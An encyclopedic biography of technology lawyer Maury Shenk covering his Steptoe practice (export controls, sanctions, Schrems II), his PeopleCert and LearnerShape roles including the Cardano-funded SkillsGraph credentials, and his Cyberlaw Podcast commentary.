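# Maury Shenk: technology lawyer, LearnerShape founder and Cyberlaw Podcast commentator

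## Legal training and practice at Steptoe & Johnson

Maury Shenk is a technology lawyer who qualified in the United States and England. He is a former managing partner of the London office of Steptoe & Johnson, an international law firm that began in the US and now trades as Steptoe LLP. Shenk is also a company director and investor, a co-founder of the education-technology company LearnerShape, and a recurring commentator on the Cyberlaw Podcast, Stewart Baker's show about technology, security and law. Most of the public information about his legal career comes from Steptoe or from Shenk himself.

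### Education and bar admissions

Shenk graduated magna cum laude from Harvard College in 1988 with an A.B. The career timeline in More to Law's *Maury Shenk update 2011* (2011) gives his subject as History and Science. After Harvard, he worked for a year as a paralegal, then spent three years at Stanford Law School. According to Steptoe, he earned his law degree (J.D.) with distinction in 1992, was a member of the Order of the Coif (an honour society for top law graduates) and was managing editor of the student-run *Stanford Journal of International Law*.

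Shenk clerked from 1992 to 1993 for Judge Pamela Ann Rymer of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states. A law clerk researches the judge's cases and helps draft opinions, usually for a year or two straight after law school.

He also worked as a computer programmer, according to an undated biography from Z/Yen, a London think tank and consultancy, but the biography gives no employer or years. The More to Law timeline has no gap for a full-time programming job between 1984 and 2007, so this was probably student or part-time work.

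According to Martindale, a directory of lawyers, Shenk was admitted to the California bar in 1992 and the District of Columbia bar in 1993. In 2001 he became a registered foreign lawyer in England and Wales, a status that lets lawyers from other countries go into partnership with English solicitors but is not an English qualification. He later qualified as a solicitor, and Steptoe now lists him as one.

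### From Washington to London

Shenk joined Steptoe's Washington office in 1993, straight from his clerkship. He told More to Law, in an interview titled *From managing partner to management consultant*, that he chose the firm because he had always liked languages and it "had a great international law practice". Z/Yen says he is proficient in French and Russian and dabbles in five other languages. He started as an associate, became a partner, and moved to London in 2001.

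The London office was new. Steptoe, a firm of 300 lawyers, had ended ten years in Europe by giving up its practice in the former Soviet states to a rival. According to Law Gazette's *City abuzz with US merger plan*, it then found a way back through a merger with Rakisons, a London firm of 45 lawyers. That merger was complete by the time Unquote published *Berwin Leighton and Paisner finalise merger*, a notice of another law-firm merger due in May 2001. Shenk therefore probably arrived as a Washington partner among English lawyers who had just joined the firm, and he took charge of the office at some point in the next six years.

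He left Steptoe in 2007 for Trinsum, a management consultancy. He later returned as an adviser, outside the partnership, while also holding directorships and running his own business, Lily Innovation Advisors. No source gives dates for his appointment as managing partner, his qualification as a solicitor or his return to the firm. His name appears on Steptoe publications from November 2015, which suggests he had returned by then, and was still appearing in April 2024, on a comparison of AI rules in the EU, the US and the UK.

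### Telecommunications, encryption and export controls

Martindale lists twelve practice areas for Shenk, from customs and anti-money-laundering rules to wiretap law. Much of this work arises when a company wants to move a product, service or data from one country to another with different rules.

In telecommunications, Steptoe's list of Shenk's representative matters includes the "transactional and regulatory issues" of a multinational satellite operator's UK business. Governments license radio frequencies, so a satellite operator needs permission for its ground stations and often to serve customers in each country. Its lawyers apply for those licences, negotiate contracts for satellite capacity, and check whether the licences remain valid when a business changes owners. Another client was a large internet company that wanted to introduce services in several developing countries. For that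 kind of work, a lawyer has to check in each country whether the service counts as telecommunications and needs a licence, and whether the police can require the company to make interception possible. The US has had an interception law of this kind since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which is also on Martindale's list.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments have restricted its export because armies need it as well as banks. Until 1996, three years into Shenk's time at Steptoe, the US controlled most strong encryption as a munition. Today it is a standard example of a dual-use item, which Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* (2021) defines as one with both civilian and military uses. Export controls on such items cover software and know-how as well as goods, so sending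 a file abroad can be an export. A lawyer compares the product's technical specification with an official control list and applies for a licence if the product is on it. The lawyer also checks the buyer and the intended use, because "catch-all" rules can require a licence for an unlisted item that may end up in, say, a weapons programme.

In two client alerts in 2016, Shenk and three colleagues followed a European Commission attempt to widen these controls. The September alert covered a draft, leaked in July, that would extend the definition of dual-use items to "cyber-surveillance technology", meaning tools for covertly entering a computer or telecommunications system to monitor it, extract data or disable it. The Commission published its official proposal later in September. In October, the lawyers reported that the Commission had narrowed the definition, dropping biometrics, location trackers,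 probes and deep packet inspection (the examination of the contents of internet traffic) but keeping intrusion software and phone-interception equipment.

The proposal added a new Category 10 to the control list for named items, chiefly the monitoring centres and data-retention systems used for lawful interception. It also included a catch-all for other surveillance tools where there was evidence of a link to terrorism or to serious human rights violations in an armed conflict. The Commission wanted to control technical assistance, including spoken advice, in the same circumstances. Steptoe's lawyers warned that the definition cast "a potentially wide net" and reported a concern that it could set back cybersecurity. That concern is reasonable, since network defenders test their systems with the same kinds of tools that intruders use.

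The lawyers expected the new rules to apply no earlier than spring 2018. The rules came into force in September 2021, in a weaker form. Covington's *An Overview of the Recast EU Dual-Use Regulation* (2021) called them "a more modest evolution", with no new product categories on the EU list. The final version dropped Category 10 but kept a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items.

### Economic sanctions and the General Court case

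Economic sanctions bar or limit dealings with named people, companies or whole countries, whereas export controls mostly depend on the item being exported. A sanctions lawyer screens a client's customers against official lists, works out who owns them, applies for licences, and deals with the authorities if the client has broken the rules. In November 2015 Shenk co-wrote two alerts on US enforcement against foreign banks, one of them about a settlement by Crédit Agricole.

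The fullest example is a January 2016 alert on Iran that Shenk wrote with eight others. Iran had just met its first commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, and in return the US and the EU lifted or suspended many of their sanctions. *JCPOA Implementation Day Ushers in Extensive, but Still Risk-Fraught, Iran Sanctions Relief* (Krauland, Rathbone and colleagues, 2016) explained why the effects differed between clients. The US has "primary" sanctions, which bind Americans and American companies, and "secondary" sanctions, which can penalise foreigners who do business with Iran even when no American takes part. The US lifted most of the secondary sanctions connected with Iran's nuclear programme but kept the primary embargo. A German manufacturer could therefore resume business with Iran, with some care, while an American competitor mostly could not.

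A new general licence let foreign subsidiaries of US companies trade with Iran, but it sharply limited the help they could get from their American parents. A parent could only rewrite group policy to permit the business and let the subsidiary keep using the group's email and accounting systems. These limits also made it a problem to have an American executive in the subsidiary's management. The lawyers also warned that contracts already signed would have no permanent protection if sanctions returned. The US left the deal in 2018 and reimposed the secondary sanctions, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025) recounts, so the American part of the relief lasted less than three years.

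Steptoe's list of Shenk's matters includes a case he argued and won in the European General Court for a client under EU sanctions. The General Court sits below the EU's highest court and hears challenges to decisions of EU institutions. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, imposes the sanctions. Someone whose assets the Council has frozen can bring an action for annulment, which a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union describes as a request to annul acts "contrary to EU law".

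Much then depends on the evidence. According to another release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court annulled the freezing of funds of Post Bank Iran and three other companies because the Council had not proved the facts behind its claim that they supported nuclear proliferation. The Moldovan politicians Shor and Tauber were less successful. The judges found that violent demonstrations in Moldova had been in Russia's interests and had Russian help, and that the dissolution of the politicians' party did not make the sanctions on the two politicians obsolete.

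Steptoe doesn't name Shenk's client or give the year, and no public source links him to a particular judgment, so the firm is the only source for the success. Only a lawyer entitled to practise before a court in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA) can represent a private client in the General Court, so a US licence is not enough. Shenk probably appeared as an English solicitor. English solicitors lost that right for new cases when the Brexit transition ended on December 31, 2020, so the case was probably brought by then.

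### Data protection and the Schrems II alert

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, and its main statute on the subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018. Most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. National regulators can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4% of its annual global revenue. To comply, a company has to find out what personal data it holds, settle the legal ground for each use, and rewrite its contracts and privacy notices to match. Shenk advised several companies on this work. The GDPR also applies to many businesses outside Europe. Steptoe lists Shenk and Baker as the speakers for a December 2017 webinar on that subject.

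Sending personal data out of Europe raises a further problem, because the GDPR does not bind the receiving country's government. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy advocate and Facebook user, began the dispute that made this urgent. According to Bruegel's *New challenges to transfers of personal data from the EU*, he complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook Ireland was sending his data to its American parent, which could not shield it from US government surveillance. In 2015 the Court of Justice agreed and invalidated Safe Harbour, the agreement behind many EU-US transfers since 2000. The EU and the US replaced it with a more detailed agreement, the Privacy Shield, in 2016. The Court invalidated the Privacy Shield on July 16, 2020, in the judgment known as Schrems II.

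Steptoe published an alert, *European Court's Judgment in Schrems II Puts EU Data Flows*, the next day. The firm lists Shenk as the only author, but its current profile of him omits four of the Iran alert's nine authors, so colleagues may have contributed to this one. The alert first explains the Court's reasoning to clients. The Privacy Shield depended on an "adequacy decision", a formal finding by the European Commission that another country protects personal data well enough. The Court held that the Commission had not properly examined US surveillance law. American agencies had sweeping powers over foreigners' data, judges did little to supervise them, and Europeans had no real way to seek redress. US protection was therefore not "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU.

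The second half of the ruling, on standard contractual clauses, was harder to advise on. Many companies relied instead on these Commission-approved terms, in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. The Court upheld the clauses but added conditions, because a contract between two companies does not bind the National Security Agency. The exporter must first check how the recipient's country protects data in practice and add safeguards where needed. If the recipient cannot keep its promises, the exporter must suspend the transfer or end the contract, and if the companies do not act, the regulator must. Shenk concluded that the surveillance that led the Court to strike down the Privacy Shield was just as much a problem for data sent to the US under the clauses.

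The alert then turned to what companies could still do:

- keep the standard clauses, with closer checks on the recipient's country and extra protection, such as encryption strong enough to keep governments out;
- adopt binding corporate rules, which are privacy commitments within a group of companies that a regulator has approved, and which the Court had not considered;
- ask people for explicit consent, which they can withdraw at any time;
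- rely on necessity, for example to perform a contract with the person concerned, a ground that mostly suits occasional transfers;
- keep the data in Europe or in a country with a valid adequacy decision, which could be expensive for a business run from the US.

Companies that had relied on the Privacy Shield needed to find an alternative quickly. Regulators had been lenient for a while after the 2015 ruling, but Shenk did not promise the same leniency again. He also expected national regulators to reach different conclusions about the standard clauses, and thought small and mid-size companies might suffer most because compliance would cost them more relative to their size.

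Some of the alert is opinion. Shenk wrote, without offering evidence, that European privacy rules had made it much harder for a European rival to Facebook or Google to emerge. He also saw "little prospect" of a replacement for the Privacy Shield, partly because the US government could not in practice make further privacy commitments under its own law. No replacement came for three years, but the reason he gave turned out to be wrong. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that put new limits on surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. On that basis the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision in July 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets American companies that join it receive European data without standard clauses. The General Court dismissed a challenge to the framework in September 2025.

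## Company director, investor and founder of LearnerShape

Shenk began moving from law into business in 2007, when he joined the consultancy Trinsum after leaving Steptoe. Trinsum was largely a renamed Marakon, a strategy consultancy that had just merged with a financial advisory firm. Marakon was known for value-based management, which means judging each part of a company by whether it earns more than the cost of the capital it uses.

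He later founded Lily Innovation Advisors, a consulting firm through which he has advised companies, worked on deals and invested his own money in young companies as an angel investor. No source lists the investments. According to PeopleCert's *Maury Shenk*, an undated biography, he has more than ten years' experience in private equity and is general counsel (chief in-house lawyer) of Spring Capital. Company biographies tend to flatter their subjects, and this one says he speaks seven foreign languages, although according to Z/Yen he only dabbles in most of them.

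His most recent known directorship is at the British arm of Anduril, an American defence company that makes drones and surveillance systems. He joined that board on 31 July 2024, according to *ANDURIL INDUSTRIES UK LTD*, an entry in the UK's official company register, Companies House. The subsidiary had 29 employees and a turnover of £10.9 million in 2024, according to *Anduril Industries UK Ltd* from the company-data service Endole. It may have wanted Shenk for his advice on export controls, which a company needs when it moves military technology between the US and Britain.

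### PeopleCert

PeopleCert writes and runs professional certification exams. It began in 2000 and now offers more than 700 certifications in over 200 countries, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025. Its best-known products are ITIL, a set of practices for running IT services, and PRINCE2, a method for managing projects. It got both in July 2021 by buying their owner, Axelos, for £380 million. PeopleCert also sells language exams, including English tests that the UK Home Office accepts for visas. In October 2025 it bought City & Guilds, a British provider of vocational qualifications.

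Shenk became a director of the group's British company on 13 March 2014, according to Companies House's *PEOPLECERT UK LTD*. Companies House's *PEOPLECERT WISDOM LIMITED* shows that he joined the board of that holding company, which PeopleCert set up for the Axelos purchase, in 2021. The same year he joined the board of its subsidiary, which issued bonds. He left all three boards on 2 February 2024. Two new directors arrived that day and another had left a week earlier, so his departure was part of a wider reshuffle.

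He remains at PeopleCert as company secretary of all three companies, a post he already held at the bond issuer. A company secretary keeps the official registers, files documents with Companies House and makes sure the board follows proper procedure, but has no vote on the board. The 2025 annual report lists three directors of PeopleCert Wisdom Limited, not including Shenk. PeopleCert's biography still calls him a "Board Member", which is out of date for these companies. In an undated profile on the Cardano forum, under the name Maury, he describes himself as PeopleCert's director and general counsel. Many companies have one lawyer serve as both secretary and general counsel, so he may well still be general counsel too.

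### LearnerShape and the reskilling pipeline

Shenk co-founded LearnerShape in 2019 and became its chief executive. The company dates from 20 April that year, according to Companies House's *LEARNERSHAPE LTD*, but Shenk traced the ideas back to 2017 in his first post on the company's blog, in January 2020. Private investors and a grant from Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, funded the company.

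In that post on the LearnerShape blog, Shenk began with forecasts that automation would destroy large numbers of jobs. He took no side on whether new jobs would make up for the losses and relied only on the weaker claim that the content of jobs would change a lot, which he called an "effective certainty". Employers would then have to choose between retraining their staff and replacing them, and he thought retraining usually worked better. Amazon had promised $700 million to retrain about 100,000 American employees by 2025, and AT&T about $1 billion for a similar number. At roughly $7,000 per employee at Amazon and $10,000 at AT&T, the spending was large enough to make it worth knowing which course each person should take.

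A month later Shenk, in *The Reskilling Pipeline*, divided the work into four steps:

1. assess the skills a person already has ("point A");
2. decide which skills the person or the employer will need ("point B");
3. find a learning pathway from A to B;
4. deliver the courses.

Most companies in the market did one or two of these steps. LearnerShape aimed at step 3. Coursera and LinkedIn Learning were also building pathways for corporate customers, but from their own courses, while LearnerShape's would draw on courses from any provider. Shenk also had ideas for using machine learning to predict future skill needs in step 2. He planned to find partners for the other steps.

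Starting at step 3 causes problems when an employer misjudges what a worker can do, because the software then recommends the wrong course. In a 2021 funding proposal, Shenk called understanding a person's current skills "a key challenge", and most of LearnerShape's documented work from then on concerned proof of those skills, which belongs to step 1.

The commercial product was also late. Shenk had planned to launch it in 2020, but a later start-up listing, Gust's *LearnerShape*, gives a staff of six and a target of mid-2021 for the commercial release, after test versions. The company intended to charge subscription and set-up fees. In the 2021 proposal, Shenk wrote that LearnerShape was living from project to project and would seek its first large investment once it had "sufficient commercial traction". It probably had few paying customers at that point.

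### Comparing skills across frameworks

A skills framework is a standard list of skills, often linked to jobs. The US government publishes one called O*NET, the EU has one called ESCO, and industries and employers have their own. One list may contain "data analysis" where another has "interpret statistical information", and a computer that looks for matching words will miss the connection.

LearnerShape stored skills as a graph, a network in which each point is a skill and each link connects two related skills, such as statistics and data analysis. A plain list can't record those links. The company published its code for recommending courses and jobs as lsgraph, an open-source library that anyone may read and reuse. This was a change from January 2020, when Shenk said the technical details were confidential.

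The library works with any framework because it uses machine learning to judge how close two skills are in meaning. In a 2023 proposal, LearnerShape named embedding models as one likely tool for a related feature. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, $a$ and $b$, is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

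$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score near 1 means the arrows point almost the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. "Data analysis" and "interpret statistical information" should score high even though they share no words. The same comparison can match a person to a job. It can also help with step 3 of the pipeline, which takes the skills the job needs, removes those the person has, and looks for courses that teach the rest.

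Shenk argued in 2021 that this made a skills certificate from one framework comparable with a certificate from any other, so that one system could serve everyone. That goes too far, because similar wording does not mean a similar standard. A weekend course and a professional exam can both certify "project management", and an employer would still have to decide how far to trust the issuer.

### One credential on SkillsGraph

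LearnerShape tried to address the issue of trust with SkillsGraph. It lets a person record a skill, requests confirmation from someone else, and puts proof of the confirmation on Cardano, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep and none can rewrite alone.

Suppose an analyst, Ana, wants to show that she can use SQL, a language for querying databases. She enters the skill's name, a short description and a type (education, work or general). She also lists people or organisations that can vouch for her, such as a former manager. According to LearnerShape's *Requesting authentication of your skills*, the system emails the manager, who accepts or refuses the request.

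If the manager accepts, SkillsGraph produces a verifiable credential, a digital statement that software can check. The format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. According to LearnerShape's *Standards compliance*, the company followed these standards so that SkillsGraph could work with other identity software.

The next part depends on Atala PRISM, an identity system for Cardano. It gives Ana a decentralised identifier, a digital name that she can prove is hers with a secret cryptographic key. Unlike an ordinary online identity, the identifier doesn't depend on an account with a company such as LinkedIn. It ties the credential to Ana, so nobody else can present it as their own.

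PRISM then puts a proof on the blockchain, but not the credential itself. It runs the credential through a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a large number. Anyone with the credential can compute the number again in an instant, but nobody can work backwards from the number to the credential. LearnerShape's *Blockchain authentication and credential privacy* describes the result as a Merkle proof, after a method for covering many records with one number. With four credentials whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the number that goes on the chain is

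$$H(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)),$$

where $H$ is the hash function. To check the first credential, an employer needs only the credential, $h_2$ and the combined hash of the other two. For a thousand credentials, ten extra hashes are enough.

When Ana applies for a job, the employer's software repeats the calculation and compares the answer with the number on the chain. If Ana has changed "basic SQL" to "advanced SQL", the numbers won't match.

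This protects well against forgery, but it doesn't show whether the manager told the truth. In the first version, a friend with an email address could have posed as the manager. LearnerShape's *The future of SkillsGraph* includes stronger checks on the people who issue credentials in its list of improvements.

The first version was also less decentralised than people might expect of a blockchain system. Whoever ran a copy of SkillsGraph held users' personal data and secret keys in a database, protected by a username and password. LearnerShape planned to let people keep both in their own digital wallets. The available version of PRISM did not yet work outside Cardano's test network, so the proofs went there, without the security guarantees of the main network. LearnerShape acknowledged that this would do for a trial but not for real use.

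### Five bids to Project Catalyst

Most of SkillsGraph's funding came from Project Catalyst, Cardano's community fund, where holders of the cryptocurrency ada vote on proposals. LearnerShape led four bids and was a partner in a fifth.

| Round | Project | Sought | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund 6 | Universal Skills Authentication | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Fund 7 | Skills credentials, led by PACE | $24,500 | $24,500 |
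| Fund 8 | PeopleCert DevOps pilot | $46,200 | $46,200 |
| Fund 9 | SkillsGraph v2 | $49,460 | nothing |
| Fund 10 | AI recommendation and authentication | 208,250 ada | nothing |

The Fund 6 proposal paid for the first version of SkillsGraph. Lido Nation's *Universal Skills Authentication*, on a Cardano community website, contains the full proposal. The largest item was $18,000 for a web application, followed by $15,000 for the two authentication protocols, $10,000 for the skills framework, and $5,000 for design and project management. Shenk led the project, and Jonathan Street, LearnerShape's head of data science, led the technical work.

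Shenk told the voters he had "worked on digital authentication issues for more than 25 years". Counting back from 2021, he would have started by 1996, when he was a young lawyer at Steptoe and American states were passing their first laws on digital signatures. The claim is believable if it includes legal advice, but no source lists such work from those years. The summary in Project Catalyst's *Universal Skills Authentication* more loosely gives "25+ yrs" of experience in authentication, education, data science and coding together.

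LearnerShape had to start before the PRISM developers released their tools publicly. In his progress reports, Shenk complained that other users could cause the access system to fail, and that his team depended on "black box" code that might change at any time. He wanted a more robust version before using SkillsGraph for a real pilot. Delivery slipped towards May 2022. The team then put a working proof of concept online, with documentation and open code, most of what the proposal had promised.

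The smaller Fund 7 project was meant to try the technology on Cardano's own community. PACE, a group of Cardano volunteers and developers, would choose a skill, possibly the programming language Haskell, and issue credentials to people who could show they had it. The Lido Nation copy of the plan budgets for 350 hours at $70 an hour, with LearnerShape providing guidance and development support. According to Lido Nation's *PACE*, the project is complete and fully paid. PACE chose the number of credentials issued as one measure of success, but no source gives that number.

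The Fund 8 project was the most ambitious of the three funded projects. PeopleCert would offer blockchain versions of its certificates in DevOps, a way of working that combines writing software with running it. The project suited SkillsGraph because PeopleCert already examined its candidates and employers had reason to trust it. Under the plan in Lido Nation's *PeopleCert DevOps Pilot on Cardano*, PeopleCert would sell the certificates, LearnerShape would record them on the blockchain, and a third company, ProofSpace, would deliver them to an app on the candidate's phone. The partners expected the first certificates in October 2022 and hoped for several thousand within a year.

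The pilot missed that timetable, as LearnerShape admitted in its 2023 bid to Fund 10. By then the partners had added other PeopleCert qualifications and a university, and they hoped to go live in late 2023 or early 2024, according to LearnerShape's *Global certification company and international university*. Lido Nation lists the grant as complete and fully paid, but no source shows that any PeopleCert candidate received a blockchain certificate. Nobody published the number of certificates, which is odd because it was the project's main measure of success.

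Shenk also sat on PeopleCert's board when LearnerShape applied for the grant. He had said so in the Fund 6 proposal, where he named PeopleCert as his key partner for reaching the market. The Fund 8 proposal linked to that earlier project and mentioned LearnerShape's "longstanding close relationship" with PeopleCert's management, but it left out the directorship. PeopleCert took none of the grant and expected to spend several thousand dollars of its own. Even so, voters who read only the Fund 8 proposal could have taken PeopleCert's interest as a sign of independent demand.

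Voters turned down the next two bids. The first, in Lido Nation's *LearnerShape SkillsGraph v2*, was for a full version to replace the proof of concept. The second would have joined SkillsGraph to lsgraph, the closest Shenk's company came to combining its two lines of work. In the plan, which Lido Nation reproduces, a user would submit authenticated skills and a job description, and the software would return a similarity score. LearnerShape presented the result as an open alternative to LinkedIn, whose control over user data it disliked. Lido Nation's *Skills* records the second bid as "not approved", with no money received.

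### LearnerShape in 2026

CorpSignals' *Learnershape Ltd* lists LearnerShape as active, which here means only that the company has not been dissolved. LearnerShape filed its yearly confirmation statement, which tells Companies House that its registered details are correct, on 19 April 2026.

LearnerShape's accounts suggest a very small business. According to Endole's *Learnershape Ltd*, it had about £1,470 in the bank on 30 April 2025, too little to pay a development team for long. Its net assets were about £57,000, less than half the figure of a year earlier, and Shenk was the only director. In December 2025 it moved its registered office from London to an address in East Grinstead that it shares with dozens of other companies. No source shows a new product or customer since the Fund 10 bid. The company was probably still doing a little business in the year to April 2025, because it filed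 full accounts when a company with no transactions could have filed simpler dormant ones.

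## Panellist and guest host on the Cyberlaw Podcast

From 2014 until at least January 2024, Shenk was a recurring panellist on the Cyberlaw Podcast, a weekly programme about technology, security, privacy and government. Its host, Stewart Baker, is a Washington lawyer and a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. According to Baker's biography in *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, he was also the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security. Baker was a partner at Steptoe, where he and Shenk were colleagues.

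### How the podcast worked

Baker (2014), in *The Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast*, recalled debating privacy and security law at the office the year before with two of his partners, Michael Vatis and Jason Weinstein, both former Justice Department officials. In early 2014 the three turned these debates into a podcast under Steptoe's name. Lawfare, a website on national security law, soon began to carry it too, after one of its editors became "a bit hooked", as Wittes (2014) put it in *The Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast*.

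Most episodes have a news roundup and an interview with an author, official or researcher. In the roundup, Baker hands each story to a panellist, who explains it and then usually responds to Baker's opinion of it. Steptoe kept some distance from those opinions. In *Episode 248*, from January 2019, Baker introduced the show as "made possible by but not endorsed by" the firm.

The podcast's regular run ended with episode 500 in April 2024, and Baker has made occasional episodes since. In May 2025 he interviewed the law professor Orin Kerr and wrote that the podcast was back "briefly" (Cyberlaw Podcast, 2025).

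### Shenk's record of appearances

In 2018 Baker introduced Shenk as the former managing partner of the London office and "now an adviser on European technology and cybersecurity issues". Shenk joined from London and took many of the European stories, but he also covered China and India. In March 2015, for example, he gave his view of China's toughening policy on American technology (Cyberlaw Podcast, 2015).

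Shenk was a panellist and guest host, never a permanent co-host. In an archive of the Cyberlaw Podcast (2015), his name first appears in the show notes from 16 April 2014. The archive starts at episode nine, so he may have appeared on an earlier episode. By 15 July 2014 he and Baker were doing a roundup without any other panellist.

Nobody has published a full count of Shenk's appearances. Podchaser's *Stewart Baker*, a podcast directory entry, credits him with a single guest episode, which is far too low. He is named in the notes for 4 of 21 episodes from March to July 2014, and in 13 of the 48 sets of notes for 2019 in the archive of the Cyberlaw Podcast (2019). At those rates, he would have appeared in about 95 to 135 of the 500 episodes, though other years may have differed.

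He hosted at least one episode alone, number 293. In March 2019 he and two others stood in for Baker on episode 254, where he interviewed James Griffiths, a journalist in Hong Kong, about Griffiths's book *The Great Firewall of China*.

Transcripts of the Cyberlaw Podcast are better evidence of what Shenk said than the podcast's notes. Baker wrote most of the notes himself, and readers can easily mistake his jokes for Shenk's views. In late 2016, for example, Baker joked in the notes that the EU "of course chooses more" privacy regulation when it has the choice, and added only "Maury Shenk explains."

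### ZTE, Kaspersky and Assange

The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Episode 224* dates from early July 2018, when the US and China were fighting over ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. The US Commerce Department had barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which threatened to put it out of business. President Trump then offered the company relief, and the Senate tried to cancel it through the annual defence bill.

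Baker pointed out that the White House had objected "strongly" to the Senate's move but had not threatened a veto. Shenk agreed that this mattered. He said that too much else depended on the defence bill for a president to veto it lightly, and that Trump, who negotiated by shifting his position, might care more about announcing a view than getting his way on it.

Shenk saw the same flexibility in the rules on Chinese investment. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had apparently persuaded Trump to rely on a reformed CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, instead of sanctions. Shenk took this as a sign of more conventional policy behind the "trade war bluster".

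A listener had asked whether Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, might get a deal too. Shenk thought it less likely, partly because of the politics around Russia and partly because Kaspersky was much smaller. He said, "Russia doesn't care about Kaspersky like China cares about ZTE." He was right about both companies. The Commerce Department lifted its ban on ZTE later that month, and in 2024 it banned the sale of Kaspersky's software in the US.

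The two men came closer to disagreeing over a Pew survey. According to Baker, 72% of Americans believed that the big social media companies censored views the companies found objectionable. Shenk thought there was probably some censorship, since media companies tended to lean left, and he sided with Baker on free speech. But he said the evidence suggested that right-wing voters were more easily swayed by social media. Baker replied that people who thought conservatives were stupid had designed those studies to prove it, then added that he could be wrong. Neither man named a study.

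*Episode 240* of the Cyberlaw Podcast, from November 2018, takes its title from the Paris Call, a set of principles for cyberspace that governments and companies had just signed. Shenk took no part in that discussion. Megan Reiss of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that the principles would mean much without the major cyber powers. Baker objected to a provision against companies hacking back at their attackers and called the rest "warm porridge".

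Shenk discussed Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who was then living in Ecuador's embassy in London. In an unrelated case, federal prosecutors in Virginia had filed a document that mentioned the need to keep the charges against Assange sealed. Shenk thought this was a mistake, perhaps because one prosecutor was working on both cases. Baker suggested more specifically that the prosecutor had reused the text of an earlier request and failed to replace Assange's name everywhere. Shenk agreed, and Baker concluded that there was a secret indictment.

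Baker said Assange would have done better to go to the US and take a four-year sentence, because he would already be free. Shenk said that British police would arrest Assange if he ever stepped outside the embassy, and that the affair "could go on for many more years". Police arrested Assange five months later, after Ecuador withdrew its protection, and the US then unsealed an indictment. The case lasted until a plea deal in June 2024.

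### Disagreements over Europe

Shenk did not discuss European regulation in either 2018 episode, so the evidence on that subject comes mostly from the notes of Baker, who was openly hostile to it. In a spring 2015 episode, which Lawfare's *Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast* summarises, Baker and Shenk discussed Günther Oettinger, the EU's commissioner for the digital economy. Baker nicknamed him "Mad Dog" and accused him of wanting to regulate American companies until European ones could compete. That September they discussed the court adviser's opinion against Safe Harbour, the data agreement that the EU's highest court struck down soon afterwards. In his notes for the Cyberlaw Podcast (2015), Baker described the opinion as one of several "flamboyant European attacks on US sovereignty".

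Shenk was more sympathetic to European regulators than Baker was, but Baker seldom recorded Shenk's reasons. In February 2019 a House of Commons committee published a harsh report on disinformation. Baker thought the committee's real complaint was that Facebook had helped the Leave side win the Brexit vote, and noted that Shenk took "a more nuanced view". In the same episode Shenk defended a *New York Times* report that India was planning Chinese-style internet censorship, while Baker thought India was mainly copying Europe.

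In April 2019 Shenk reported that Germany's data protection commissioner would not let the police store data in Amazon's cloud. The commissioner feared that American authorities could obtain it under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets them demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Baker called the commissioner a hypocrite, citing a Justice Department paper's argument that an international treaty on cybercrime had implicitly allowed such remote access for years.

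That November Shenk reported that the EU had made Google exclude data on visits to health-related sites from its advertising system. Google auctions advertising space while a page is loading, and bidders need some information to decide what to offer. If it shows that someone has been reading about cancer or depression, it can reveal an illness to many companies at once. The GDPR gives health data special protection for reasons like this. Baker, who called Brussels "the capital of mistrusting Google", was not surprised.

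Shenk criticised some European regulation. In his 2020 alert on Schrems II, he partly blamed Europe's privacy rules for the lack of a European rival to Google or Facebook, a view in line with Baker's. In January 2016, on the Cyberlaw Podcast (2016), he gave Baker the welcome news that the European Court of Human Rights had issued a decision that helped companies with what Baker called "sane corporate security programs". This was probably *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, in which the court had just accepted that an employer could monitor an engineer's messages on a work account. The court's Grand Chamber reversed the decision in 2017.

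### Hosting episode 293

Shenk hosted episode 293 on 16 December 2019 and wrote its notes in the first person, so they are a better guide to his opinions. His panellists included Nate Jones, a former Microsoft lawyer, and Nick Weaver, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

They began with China, which had ordered government offices to remove foreign software and equipment within three years. Arm China, a chip designer, was also planning products with "state-approved" cryptography. Shenk and Weaver expected technical problems but saw "a clear Chinese agenda to lose dependency on US suppliers". Shenk did not think the "phase one" trade deal that the United States and China had apparently just agreed would end their technology rivalry.

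Weaver then discussed Plundervolt, a flaw in Intel processors. An attacker who already controls a computer's operating system can use it to lower the processor's voltage at a chosen moment. This causes errors inside a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the operating system, and the attacker can work out encryption keys from the wrong results. Intel had fixed the immediate flaw, but Weaver thought the attack was a sign of bigger problems for the company.

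Shenk discussed a ruling by the federal appeals court in Atlanta on insurance for spear-phishing, which is fraud through emails written to deceive a particular person. The case was probably *Principle Solutions v. Ironshore*, which the court had decided a week earlier. An employee had sent $1.7 million to criminals after receiving an email that appeared to come from a company executive. The insurer argued that the email had not directly caused the loss, because other people and events came between it and the payment. The court disagreed and made the insurer pay.

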